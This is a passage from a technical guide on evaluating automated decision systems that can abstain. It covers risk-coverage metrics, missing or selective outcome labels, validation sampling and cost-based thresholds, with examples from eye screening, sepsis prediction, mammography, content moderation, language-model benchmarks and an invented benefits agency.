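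The silent error rate is selective risk multiplied by coverage (2% × 80% = 1.6%). Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the silent error rate "generalized risk" and explain when each measure is appropriate. Selective risk is the chance of an error in a case the system has accepted, so it suits a claimant who has just received an automatic decision. The silent error rate is the chance that a case will be both wrong and accepted, before anyone knows whether the system will accept it, so it suits an agency that wants to know how many undetected errors to expect from all the claims it receives.

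### Comparing systems across thresholds

A supplier can easily change the threshold, and two systems tested at different thresholds are hard to compare. A risk-coverage curve shows the results at every threshold. The analyst sorts the test cases from the lowest risk score to the highest, accepts them one at a time, and plots selective risk against coverage after each one. The curve ends at 100% coverage, where selective risk equals the error rate of the system with no control.

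For the invented claims, a constant score gives a flat line at 6%. Score C from the previous section, which assigned 0.02 to 8,000 claims and 0.22 to the other 2,000, gives a curve that stays at 2% up to 80% coverage and then climbs to 6%. The compressed version of CorrectGuard has an AUC above chance, but its curve passes 10% before coverage reaches 2%.

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, or AURC. If R(c) is the selective risk at coverage *c*, then

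AURC = ∫₀¹ R(c) dc

The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Traub and colleagues found that it gives far too much weight to errors with very low risk scores. If the claim ranked safest of 10,000 is wrong and the next two are correct, selective risk is 100% after one accepted claim, 50% after two and 33% after three. That first error keeps raising the average up to full coverage, and it adds about 14 times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking.

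The distortion can reverse a comparison. Traub and colleagues give a constructed example with 20 predictions in which AURC improves even though the classifier becomes less accurate and ranks its errors worse. They also found a real case in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where one method was more accurate and ranked its errors better than another but had a worse AURC. A few confident errors, out of the first method's 446, had raised its AURC. The photographs behind those few errors turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC had partly penalised the method for faulty labels.

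Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk coverage curve, or AUGRC. It averages the silent error rate, which is selective risk multiplied by coverage:

AUGRC = ∫₀¹ c · R(c) dc

At very low coverage the factor *c* is close to zero, so one early error can no longer dominate. AUGRC still gives the most weight to confident errors, which pass almost any threshold, so the danger of these errors is not a reason to prefer AURC. It weights each error in proportion to the number of thresholds the error would pass, so an error at the safest position counts twice as much as one in the middle. If some errors do more damage than others, the analyst can include that damage directly in the loss, which is better than relying on the errors' position in the ranking.

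When every error counts the same, AUGRC depends on only two things, the accuracy *a* of the system and the AUC with which the score ranks errors above correct decisions:

AUGRC = (1 − AUC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The invented system has an accuracy of 0.94. Score A, which gave every claim the same number, has an AUC of 0.5 and an AUGRC of 3.0%, half the overall error rate. Score C has an AUC of 0.78 and an AUGRC of 1.4%. A score that ranked every error above every correct decision would have an AUGRC of 0.18%, the lowest possible at this accuracy. The uncalibrated score B also has an AUGRC of 1.4%, because AUGRC does not measure calibration.

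Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six data sets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. The rankings were stable under both measures across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance does not explain the disagreement. This shows that the choice of measure matters in practice, but the reason to prefer AUGRC is how the two measures treat an error, which is clear from their formulas alone.

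AUGRC is the better figure for choosing between systems or scores before anyone has fixed a threshold, provided the systems are tested on the same cases. It is poor for judging a control in use, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. An agency with staff to read 2,000 files a month gains nothing from a system that does well only when it holds half the claims for review. Traub and colleagues suggest using a partial area when some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant. Once the threshold is fixed, the figures that matter are the selective risk and coverage at that threshold.

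### Patients without a result in eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Software can detect it in photographs of the eye, but some photographs are unreadable, often because the patient has small pupils or a cataract. How a study counts patients with unreadable photographs can affect whether the software meets its target.

IDx-DR was the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks the photographs and gives no result if their quality is too low. Otherwise, it reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it in primary care clinics. It detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it (sensitivity) and cleared 90.7%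 of patients who did not (specificity). It gave a result for 96.1% of patients.

That last figure is 819 of the 852 patients for whom expert graders had established the right answer. The other 33 never got a result from the software, and Abràmoff and colleagues left them out of both accuracy rates. Ten of them had the disease. The trial's counts allow a reader to work out two other ways of treating them:

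| How the 33 patients count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 173 / 198 = 87.4% | 556 / 621 = 89.5% |
| As positive, because they go to a specialist | 183 / 208 = 88.0% | 556 / 644 = 86.3% |
| As negative, because they go home | 173 / 208 = 83.2% | 579 / 644 = 89.9% |

The first row differs slightly from the headline figures because the headline figures are adjusted for the trial's recruitment of extra patients with high blood sugar. The trial's targets were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The software meets both targets if the 33 patients see a specialist, but misses the sensitivity target if they go home. Clinics should immediately retest or refer any patient without a result, according to the device's labelling (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* with the FDA's summary of the evidence), so counting these patients as positive is fair for a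 clinic that follows the label.

The trial also has a "worst case" analysis, in which sensitivity falls to 80.7%. This analysis covers 40 patients whose expert grading was missing, not the patients whom the software could not assess. The FDA's summary is confusing about how many patients had no result, giving 33 in one passage and 38 in another.

The 96.1% is also the rate after repeated attempts. Only 64.7% of patients completed the set of four photographs on the first try. Others needed up to five retries, and 23.6% needed drops to widen their pupils. A clinic without time for retries would see a much higher abstention rate with the same software. The equivalent in the invented claims system would be to report only the claims still on hold after every claimant had sent new documents.

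A report can convert sensitivity and specificity into the measures used for the claims. Of the 819 patients with a result, the software missed the disease in 25 and gave a positive result to 65 who did not have it, so the selective risk was 90 / 819, or 11%. This figure counts a missed disease that can lead to blindness the same as an unnecessary visit to a specialist. Innolitics also gives the accuracy of each output, with 73% of positive results and 96% of negative results correct. A report on accepted decisions needs the same separation wherever one kind of error does more harm than another. The developers later tested a new version on 850 patients from the same trial, with "diagnosability" as a primary endpoint alongside sensitivity and specificity, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

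Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021), in *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, counted a photograph as positive if the software could not read it. They chose this rule in advance because Australian guidelines require a referral when nobody can see the retina. They reported a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.7%. Counting unreadable photographs as positive can only raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Under this rule, software that abstained on every patient would reach 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, so a reader needs both figures and the number of abstentions.

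Scheetz and colleagues still excluded 33 of their 236 patients, mostly because the human graders had no readable image from which to establish the correct diagnosis. Sensitivity would fall to 85.9% if all 33 had the disease, and specificity would fall to 76.1% if none did. The software had cleared 7 of the 33, although the graders could not read their photographs. Counting an abstention as a referral also assumes that the patient sees a specialist. Of the 28 people the study referred for any reason, the researchers could reach 15, and 9 of those had seen one.

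*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a test, in a screening programme in Dominica, of software that grades every photograph and never abstains. The software normally asks for a new photograph when the quality is poor, but the researchers did not use that function. A human grader found the photographs of both eyes unreadable in 52 of the 587 patients and would have referred all 52. The software cleared 20 of them. Its sensitivity was 77.5% counting these 52 patients as needing referral and 81.4% excluding them. Kemp and colleagues consider the second figure a better guide to the algorithm, but point out that the programme has to provide for the unreadable cases, because those patients need an examination too.

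A very low abstention rate can mean that the quality check isn't working. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested software at a community health centre in Punjab, India. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes unreadable. The software accepted 682, a coverage of 99%, so it rejected at most 4, and its specificity for readability was 8%. It accepted all 21 of the unreadable eyes that had cataracts. To find this fault, the researchers needed people to examine the photographs that the software had accepted, because reviewing only its rejections would have shown nothing wrong.

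### How often language models guess

Published figures for language models often use another denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs it, argued in a November 2025 launch post that scoring only correct answers rewards models for attempting every question. The current version has 3,000 questions, and the models decide when to decline, with no external threshold.

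The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. In October 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, which means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers were wrong.

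The results for Claude Fable 5.1 show how far the measures can differ. It had the highest accuracy in the October results, with 68% of all questions right, and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46. It therefore got about 22% wrong, which is its silent error rate, and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Its selective risk, leaving aside partly right answers, was 22 / 90, or about 24%, and its hallucination rate was 22 / 32, or about 69%.

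The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Carbon's results are more attractive for a control that can pass unanswered cases to a person. If nobody can take over, Fable's extra correct answers may be worth more.

The rate is informative when reported alongside accuracy. A low rate alone does not prove knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that most models could answer, so the later figure of 59% does not show that OpenAI's models had got worse again.

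The denominator also includes questions that the model declined but might have answered correctly, and the test cannot count them. The invented agency can count its needless holds because its system proposes a decision on every claim, even those it holds.

### A minimum report

A report on a control should give counts as well as percentages, so readers can recalculate the rates with a different denominator. In the invented example below, officials correct nine in ten errors among the held claims.

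| What to report | Invented entry | What a reader could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested and errors without the control | 10,000 claims, 600 wrong (6%) | Whether the threshold improved anything |
| Threshold and versions | 0.15; claims model 4.2, score model 1.3 | Which control the figures describe |
| Coverage and abstention rate | 8,000 accepted (80%), 2,000 held (20%) | How many cases the system left to others |
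| What happened to held cases | 2,000 flagged, none refused; no retries before counting | Whether everyone got a decision |
| Selective risk with a confidence bound | 160 of 8,000 (2%); at most 2.3% with 95% confidence | How reliable an accepted decision is |
| Silent error rate | 160 of 10,000 (1.6%) | How many errors pass unseen in the whole caseload |
| Errors caught and needless holds | 440 of 600 (73%); 1,560 of 2,000 (78%) | Whether the score does better than a lottery |
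| Accepted errors by type | 130 wrong amounts, 30 wrongful denials | How much harm the errors do |
| Wrong decisions after review | 204 of 10,000 (2%) | Whether the people who took over corrected the errors |
| The same rates for each group | A separate table by type of claimant | Whether the average applies to everyone |
| Risk-coverage curve and AUGRC, when comparing systems | AUGRC 1.4%, against 3.0% for a constant score | Whether another system would rank the same claims better |

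## Collecting validation data

Every rate reported for a control is calculated from cases whose right answers someone has established. To collect these cases, an organisation defines which cases the system will face, samples them, obtains the right answer for each, splits the sample into parts with separate uses, and freezes the part that will test the final threshold. The order matters because a careful split can't correct for wrong answers or a sample from the wrong population.

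### Defining the population and drawing the sample

The validation population should include every case that will reach the system. For the invented benefits agency, that means all claims for housing support, including those with missing payslips. Studies often leave out difficult cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the developer's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital system, so the published accuracy does not cover those patients. A validation study should keep the cases that a system can't score and, as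 with the unreadable eye photographs, count them according to what happens to them next.

The organisation must also define what counts as one decision. Epic's model computes a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Using one peak score per stay gave an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. Checking each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours gave an average AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method overstates performance because, for patients with sepsis, it uses only scores from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. Staff who respond to alerts don't know when onset will be. The invented agency would face the same choice if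 its system recalculated every payment each month.

The simplest sample is a random draw in which every case has the same chance of selection, but it contains few examples of a rare harm. Suppose that 1,000 of the 8,000 decisions the invented system issued alone were denials, 30 of them wrong, and the other 7,000 were payments, 130 of them for the wrong amount. A random sample of 1,200 accepted decisions would contain only four or five wrongful denials. The agency can check more denials on purpose, as long as it corrects for this afterwards:

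| Invented sample | In the month | Checked | Found wrong | Each stands for | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 500 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Payments | 7,000 | 700 | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Together | 8,000 | 1,200 | 28 | | 160 |

The raw error rate in the sample is 28 / 1,200, or 2.3%, which is too high because denials go wrong more often and make up too much of the sample. The corrected estimate gives each checked case *i* a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection:

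R = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here *e* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and the result is 160 / 8,000, or 2%. The sample now holds 15 wrongful denials, enough to start looking for a pattern, although the number needed to show that the error rate is below a limit depends on that limit and the confidence level. The same method works when the agency over-samples cases with scores near the threshold. It requires the agency to record each case's chance of selection, and it can't estimate the error rate for any kind of case that had no chance of being selected.

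### Outcomes that nobody observes

An organisation's past decisions often determine which outcomes it can observe. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example of this problem, which researchers call "selective labels". If a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can see what the defendant would have done if released.

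Suppose the invented agency discovers a wrongful denial only when the claimant appeals. Of the 1,000 claimants the system denied, 100 appeal and 12 win. Another 18 had equally good cases but did not appeal.

| How the invented agency counts | Wrong denials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed denials only | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Unappealed denials counted as right | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| The true position | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |

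The agency can calculate only the first two rates. One is four times too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and the other is less than half the true rate. In lending, the error usually makes the model look better than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lender knows the outcomes only for the applicants it considered least risky, so a test on those loans overestimates how well the model will do on all applicants.

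Missing outcomes can even reverse a ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm some heart disease only by passing a catheter into the arteries, and they rarely do this to a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Patients who are tested despite a normal ECG therefore often have the disease. A model trained on the tested patients can learn that a normal ECG indicates higher risk, although it indicates lower risk among everyone else.

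Three such models predicted which catheterised patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Schubert and colleagues applied them to 65,854 emergency visits by patients who had neither a catheter test nor a stress test, and compared the scores with deaths and other major cardiac events over the next 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance, so a threshold would have tended to accept the patients in most danger. The two groups had different outcome measures, which could explain some of the fall but is unlikely to explain the reversal. Models trained on types of heart attack that are easier to see on an ECG reached 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, did worst. Among untested patients, 34.3% of its lowest-scoring tenth had a major event, compared with 5.7% of its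 highest-scoring tenth.

Weights can correct for missing outcomes if the recorded information *X* fully explains who has a known outcome. In statistical terms, the chance that the outcome *y* is known must depend only on *X*:

P(known | X, y) = P(known | X)

This condition fails when staff acted on information that isn't in the file. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender that rejects applicants with a court judgment for debt, although its scorecard has no field for such judgments and would have approved them. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the ECG left the ranking reversed, while weights that also used the doctors' other information corrected it. A real hospital would rarely have all of that information on record. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that without assumptions of this kind,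 nobody can determine the average error for the whole population from the known cases, however many there are.

### Follow-up, random review and worst-case bounds

The best remedy is to wait and find out what happened to the untested people. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, could do this because Norway's cancer registry records cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. They ran the AI system on exams done at ten centres between 2004 and 2021 and evaluated a rule for reporting the lowest-scoring 70% of exams as normal.

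Radiologists found 5,977 cancers at screening, and the rule would have missed 107 of them, or 1.8%. Doctors diagnosed another 1,812 cancers in the two years after a negative exam or a false alarm, and the rule would have missed 625 of those. In total, it would have missed 732 of 7,789 cancers, or 9.4%. About 712,000 exams fall under the rule, so counting the cancers diagnosed during follow-up raises the measured selective risk nearly sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per 1,000 exams.

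Some of the 625 tumours grew quickly and may not have been visible at the exam. The screening programme had also missed all of them, so the rule would add only the other 107 cancers to those already missed, lowering sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%. A programme should use the 107 to compare the rule with two radiologists, and all 732 to tell a woman how often cancer follows a "normal" result.

Follow-up also changes which alerts count as false. The 3% of exams with the highest software scores included 344 that preceded a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds. Both radiologists had scored 226 of these as negative, so a study that took their verdicts as the right answers would have counted those 226 as false alerts. Hovda and colleagues caution that the software scored each exam as a whole, so they could not check whether a high score reflected the area where the cancer later appeared.

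When waiting won't reveal the answer, an organisation can review a random sample of the cases it would otherwise never check. The invented agency could draw 150 of the 900 unappealed denials and have officials decide them again without seeing the system's decision. If they find 3 wrongful denials, or 2%, the agency can estimate 18 among the 900 and 30 in total, which is the true number. An estimate from so small a sample is imprecise, since 3 in 150 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%.

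For a lender, a random review means approving some applicants it would normally refuse, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes as very costly. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from a lender that had approved loans at random to test a common alternative, which is to guess how refused applicants would have behaved and add the guesses to the training data. This brought only modest improvements, and correcting the evaluation helped more. Their method draws the missing outcomes at random from prior estimates of how refused applicants behave, then measures performance on accepted and refused applicants together. Using it to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%, but a lender with poor prior estimates could not expect the same.

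Cases cannot be approved at random when a wrong decision could kill someone. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose chance of neurological recovery cannot be observed because of earlier treatment decisions. It tests the model against real outcomes where these exist and against experts' estimates for the other patients. It keeps the two groups separate because averaging them together would treat the experts' estimates as facts.

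A worst-case bound requires no guesses. If *e* of *n* decisions are known to be wrong and *m* have no known answer, the error rate lies between two limits:

e / n ≤ error rate ≤ (e + m) / n

For the hypothetical denials before any review, the limits are 12 / 1,000 (1.2%) and 912 / 1,000 (91.2%). That range is too wide to help set a threshold, but it is all the agency can conclude from appeals alone. The width of the range equals the share of missing answers. If officials reviewed all 900 unappealed files and could not settle 20 of them, the range would be two percentage points wide.

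### How treatment became the right answer in the Epic sepsis model

Even when every case has a recorded answer, the record may reflect what staff did rather than what was true. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, released its first sepsis model in 2018 and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

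*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), attributes much of the gap to the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it.

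*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model depended on clinicians' own suspicions. The model's AUC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was included. It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, were also removed. By the time the model's inputs contained useful information, the staff usually had it too. A risk score for benefit claims could have the same problem if its inputs included a note that an official had asked to see the file.

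Later studies confirmed the poor result for version 1, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Version 2 is clearly better. A 2026 study of 227,091 hospital encounters by Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, and still 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. However, the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could catch a very different share of cases.

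The labels for version 2 still depend on treatment. The usual research definition, Sepsis-3, requires a clinician to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counts as not having sepsis. If the model also gave that patient a low score, the study would record a correct decision. The recorded time of onset may also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A validation study would therefore count a warning one hour before the Sepsis-3 onset as early, even though it came six hours after the average time at which these clinicians recommended starting antibiotics.

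### Decisions with more than one defensible answer

Some decisions have no single right answer to record. Reddit's volunteer moderators apply rules that each community writes, and two careful moderators can read the same rule differently. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, an April 2026 study from Reddit, O'Herlihy and Català argue that past human decisions are therefore the wrong standard for an automated moderator. Comparing the model with those decisions counts every disagreement as the model's error, even when the rule was vague or the human followed an unwritten custom.

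In one study, a second language model checked more than 193,000 moderation decisions against the written rules. It had to cite a rule before rating each decision as clearly supported, plausibly supported, or indefensible. In a random sample, 92.3% of the decisions were clearly or plausibly supported, although the moderation model's score for agreement with humans was only 45.7%. In another sample with extra contested cases, the moderation model disagreed with humans 6,760 times, and the second model rated only 19.4% of those decisions by the moderation model as indefensible. About 6% of decisions matched the human decision but had no basis in the rules, so checking only for agreement with humans would have missed these errors.

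The second sample also shows why over-sampled data needs weights. It had an indefensible rate of 12.7%, compared with 7.7% in the random sample, so an operator who used it without weights would overstate the error rate by about two thirds.

O'Herlihy and Català then tested a gate that turns automation on or off for whole communities instead of single decisions. A community passes if at least 90% of its checked decisions are defensible and the rules could also have supported the opposite decision in no more than 15% of them. Humans make all the decisions in the other communities. The gate automated 78.6% of decisions, and 2.72% of those were indefensible, compared with 5.66% of all decisions.

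The study calls this a 64.9% reduction in risk but doesn't define the term. The indefensible rate fell by (5.66 − 2.72) / 5.66, or 52%. The 64.9% fits a fall in the silent error rate, with indefensible decisions counted as errors. The study's table of gate settings lists an indefensible rate of 2.76% and a coverage of 77.4%, slightly different from the values in the text. Multiplying the table's two values gives 2.1%, which is 64.9% below a starting point of about 6.1%. The other settings in the table imply the same starting point, though it doesn't match the 5.66% in the text. Part of the 64.9% reduction comes from automating less, as with the invented lottery, so the 52% better describes how much safer the automated decisions became.

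Both figures depend on the checker. When the researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 mostly contested cases, its verdict was unstable on 44 of them, where it found the decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs. Its ratings correlated reasonably well (0.66) with those of 121 people, but the comparison covered only 30 cases. In one large community, showing the checker the full text of the rules instead of only the headings cut the share of decisions that could have gone either way from 18.2% to 7.4%. Nobody has used the gate on live decisions, so its effect in practice is unknown.

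The hypothetical agency could use the same standard for discretionary payments, such as help with "exceptional" moving costs. Two officials would each name the rule that supports a decision before rating it, and the agency would count an error only if no rule supported the decision. It should report ambiguous cases separately, because if there are many, the agency needs clearer rules, and changing the threshold won't solve the problem.

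### Splitting the data and freezing the test

The agency should use three separate datasets, as Yu and Liu require, for fitting the risk score, proposing thresholds and testing the chosen one. Otherwise it can choose a threshold that did well by chance and underestimate its risk. Suppose it compares ten versions of the invented control, all with a true selective risk of 2%, each on a different batch of 500 accepted claims. A batch contains 10 errors on average, but the one with the fewest errors will typically contain only 5 or 6. The agency would choose that version and report a selective risk of about 1%, half the true rate. The underestimate is smaller when thresholds are compared on the same claims, because they share most of their cases, but it does not disappear.

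The Reddit gate carries this risk because O'Herlihy and Català compared four settings on 270 communities and reported the results for the same communities. Some communities had as few as 25 checked decisions, and a community that size meets the 90% limit with up to 2 indefensible decisions. If its true indefensible rate were 15%, it would still meet the limit about a quarter of the time, and a count that was low by chance would then help lower the reported average. New decisions from the communities that passed would give a fairer figure. Hovda and colleagues also set their 70% cut-off on the exams they tested, but with a million exams, chance has almost no effect on the result.

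All cases from one person should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the score can be fitted to something particular to one claimant, such as an employer whose payslips the system always misreads, and appear to predict errors well because the same claimant is also in the test data. Schubert and colleagues split their training data by patient for this reason. Several cases from one person also provide less information than the same number of cases from different people. Hovda and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling women, each with all her exams, instead of single exams.

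The test data should also come from a later period than the rest. A random split puts claims from the same weeks on both sides, so the test doesn't measure how performance changes when a new form or rule is introduced. The four health systems that used version 2 of Epic's model had tuned it on older records, and the researchers tested it on patients who arrived after it went live. Even a test on later data misses changes that happen after the test period. Where outcomes take time to appear, the newest usable cases may also be old. A screening programme that follows women for two years can't include last month's exams, and the invented agency has to wait until the deadline for appeals has passed.

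Before anyone opens the test data, the agency should write down the threshold, the model versions, what counts as an error, how it will handle missing answers and what result would count as a failure. Someone outside the development team can keep the correct answers until then. If the control fails and the developers adjust the threshold in response, the test cases have become part of the tuning data, and the agency needs new ones to test the revised threshold.

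## Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold stops more of the system's errors but sends more correct decisions to people, who take time and make errors of their own. The organisation therefore has to decide how many reviews it will pay for to prevent one error. In the invented example of a claims system, the threshold of 0.15 comes from a simple comparison of costs. An organisation that cannot agree on costs can set an error rate or a number of reviews instead, although either choice also implies a cost.

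### The cost rule

Let *r* be the decision risk, *C* the cost of a wrong decision, *v* the cost of a review, and *e* the chance that the reviewer decides wrongly. If the system decides alone, the expected cost is *rC*. If a person decides, the organisation pays *v* and still bears an expected cost of *eC* for that person's errors. It should hold the case when

r · C > v + e · C

or, dividing by *C*, when

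r > v / C + e

In the invented agency, an average error costs 400, which covers the harm to the claimant and the work of correcting the decision. A review costs 40, including the claimant's wait, and officials get 5% of claims wrong. Holding a claim therefore costs 40 + 0.05 × 400 = 60, and the threshold is 60 / 400 = 0.15. This means a review is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points.

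| Invented change | Error cost | Review cost | Officials' error rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40 | 5% | 0.15 |
| Errors cost half as much | 200 | 40 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Errors cost twice as much | 800 | 40 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Errors cost ten times as much | 4,000 | 40 | 5% | 0.06 |
| Reviews cost half as much | 400 | 20 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Reviews cost twice as much | 400 | 80 | 5% | 0.25 |
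| Officials rarely err | 400 | 40 | 1% | 0.11 |
| Officials often err | 400 | 40 | 15% | 0.25 |

The threshold never falls below the officials' error rate, however serious an error is. If the agency held a claim with a 3% risk of error, it would be passing the claim to officials who err 5% of the time.

With the threshold at 0.15, the invented month costs 184,000, made up of 64,000 for the 160 errors in accepted claims and 120,000 for holding 2,000 claims. Letting the system decide every claim would cost 240,000, and having officials decide every claim would cost 600,000. Holding 2,000 claims at random would cost 312,000, more than holding none, because the agency would spend 60 on each held claim to avoid an expected error cost of 24, based on a 6% chance of error.

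The rule assumes that officials err equally often whatever the system proposed, which is reasonable if they decide each claim from scratch. If they only check the proposal, they will miss a share *m* of the system's errors, and the threshold becomes *v* / (*C*(1 − *m*)). The threshold is then 0.11 for the hypothetical officials who correct nine errors in ten, and would be 0.20 if they corrected only half. If they approved every proposal, no review would be worth its cost.

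A single average cost can also be misleading. Among the 160 accepted errors in the invented month, 130 were wrong amounts and 30 were wrongful denials. If a wrong amount costs 260 and a wrongful denial costs 1,000, the average is about 400, but applying the rule to each kind of decision gives a threshold of 0.20 for payments and 0.09 for denials. The agency should use both thresholds, since the kind of decision is known when the system proposes it.

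The best cut-off may also differ between types of case for other reasons. In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, Han, Yun and colleagues (2025) looked for the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in 194 mammograms. On a scale of 0 to 100, it was 19 for the lesions that radiologists found less suspicious and 63 for the others. The figure of 19 is based on only 17 cancers, and Han and colleagues tested it on the same cases they used to find it, so it isn't reliable enough to use elsewhere.

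### Net benefit

Medical researchers often make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, give its standard form. If *L* is the loss from treating a healthy person and *P* is the gain from treating a sick one, treatment is worthwhile above the probability

p_t = L / (L + P)

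and the net benefit of a test on *n* people is

true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

In the invented claims system, the "treatment" is a review. Holding a correct decision loses 60, and holding a wrong one gains 400 − 60 = 340, so *p*_t is again 60 / 400 = 0.15. The month's 440 caught errors and 1,560 needless holds give a net benefit of 0.0165 per claim, equivalent to catching 165 errors with no needless holds. At 340 per error, that is about 56,000, the amount the agency saved compared with letting the system decide every claim. The random holds have a net benefit of −0.021.

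Pamova and colleagues then replace the standard formula with two others and put the cut-off where the two curves cross. One formula subtracts correct negative results and the other counts false positives as a gain, so the cut-off no longer follows from the ratio of *L* to *P*. Across seven versions of three mammography systems, their method raised average sensitivity from 64% to 87% and lowered average specificity from 80% to 49%. They write in the abstract that false positives fell to a third, but their results show that they tripled.

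### Fixed limits instead of costs

Costs are hard to compare when they come in different units, such as a patient's health and a doctor's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives this as a reason for using a fixed limit instead. An organisation can set a maximum selective risk and accept as many cases as possible within it. Alternatively, it can set a minimum coverage, for instance because it has a limited number of reviewers, and make selective risk as low as possible.

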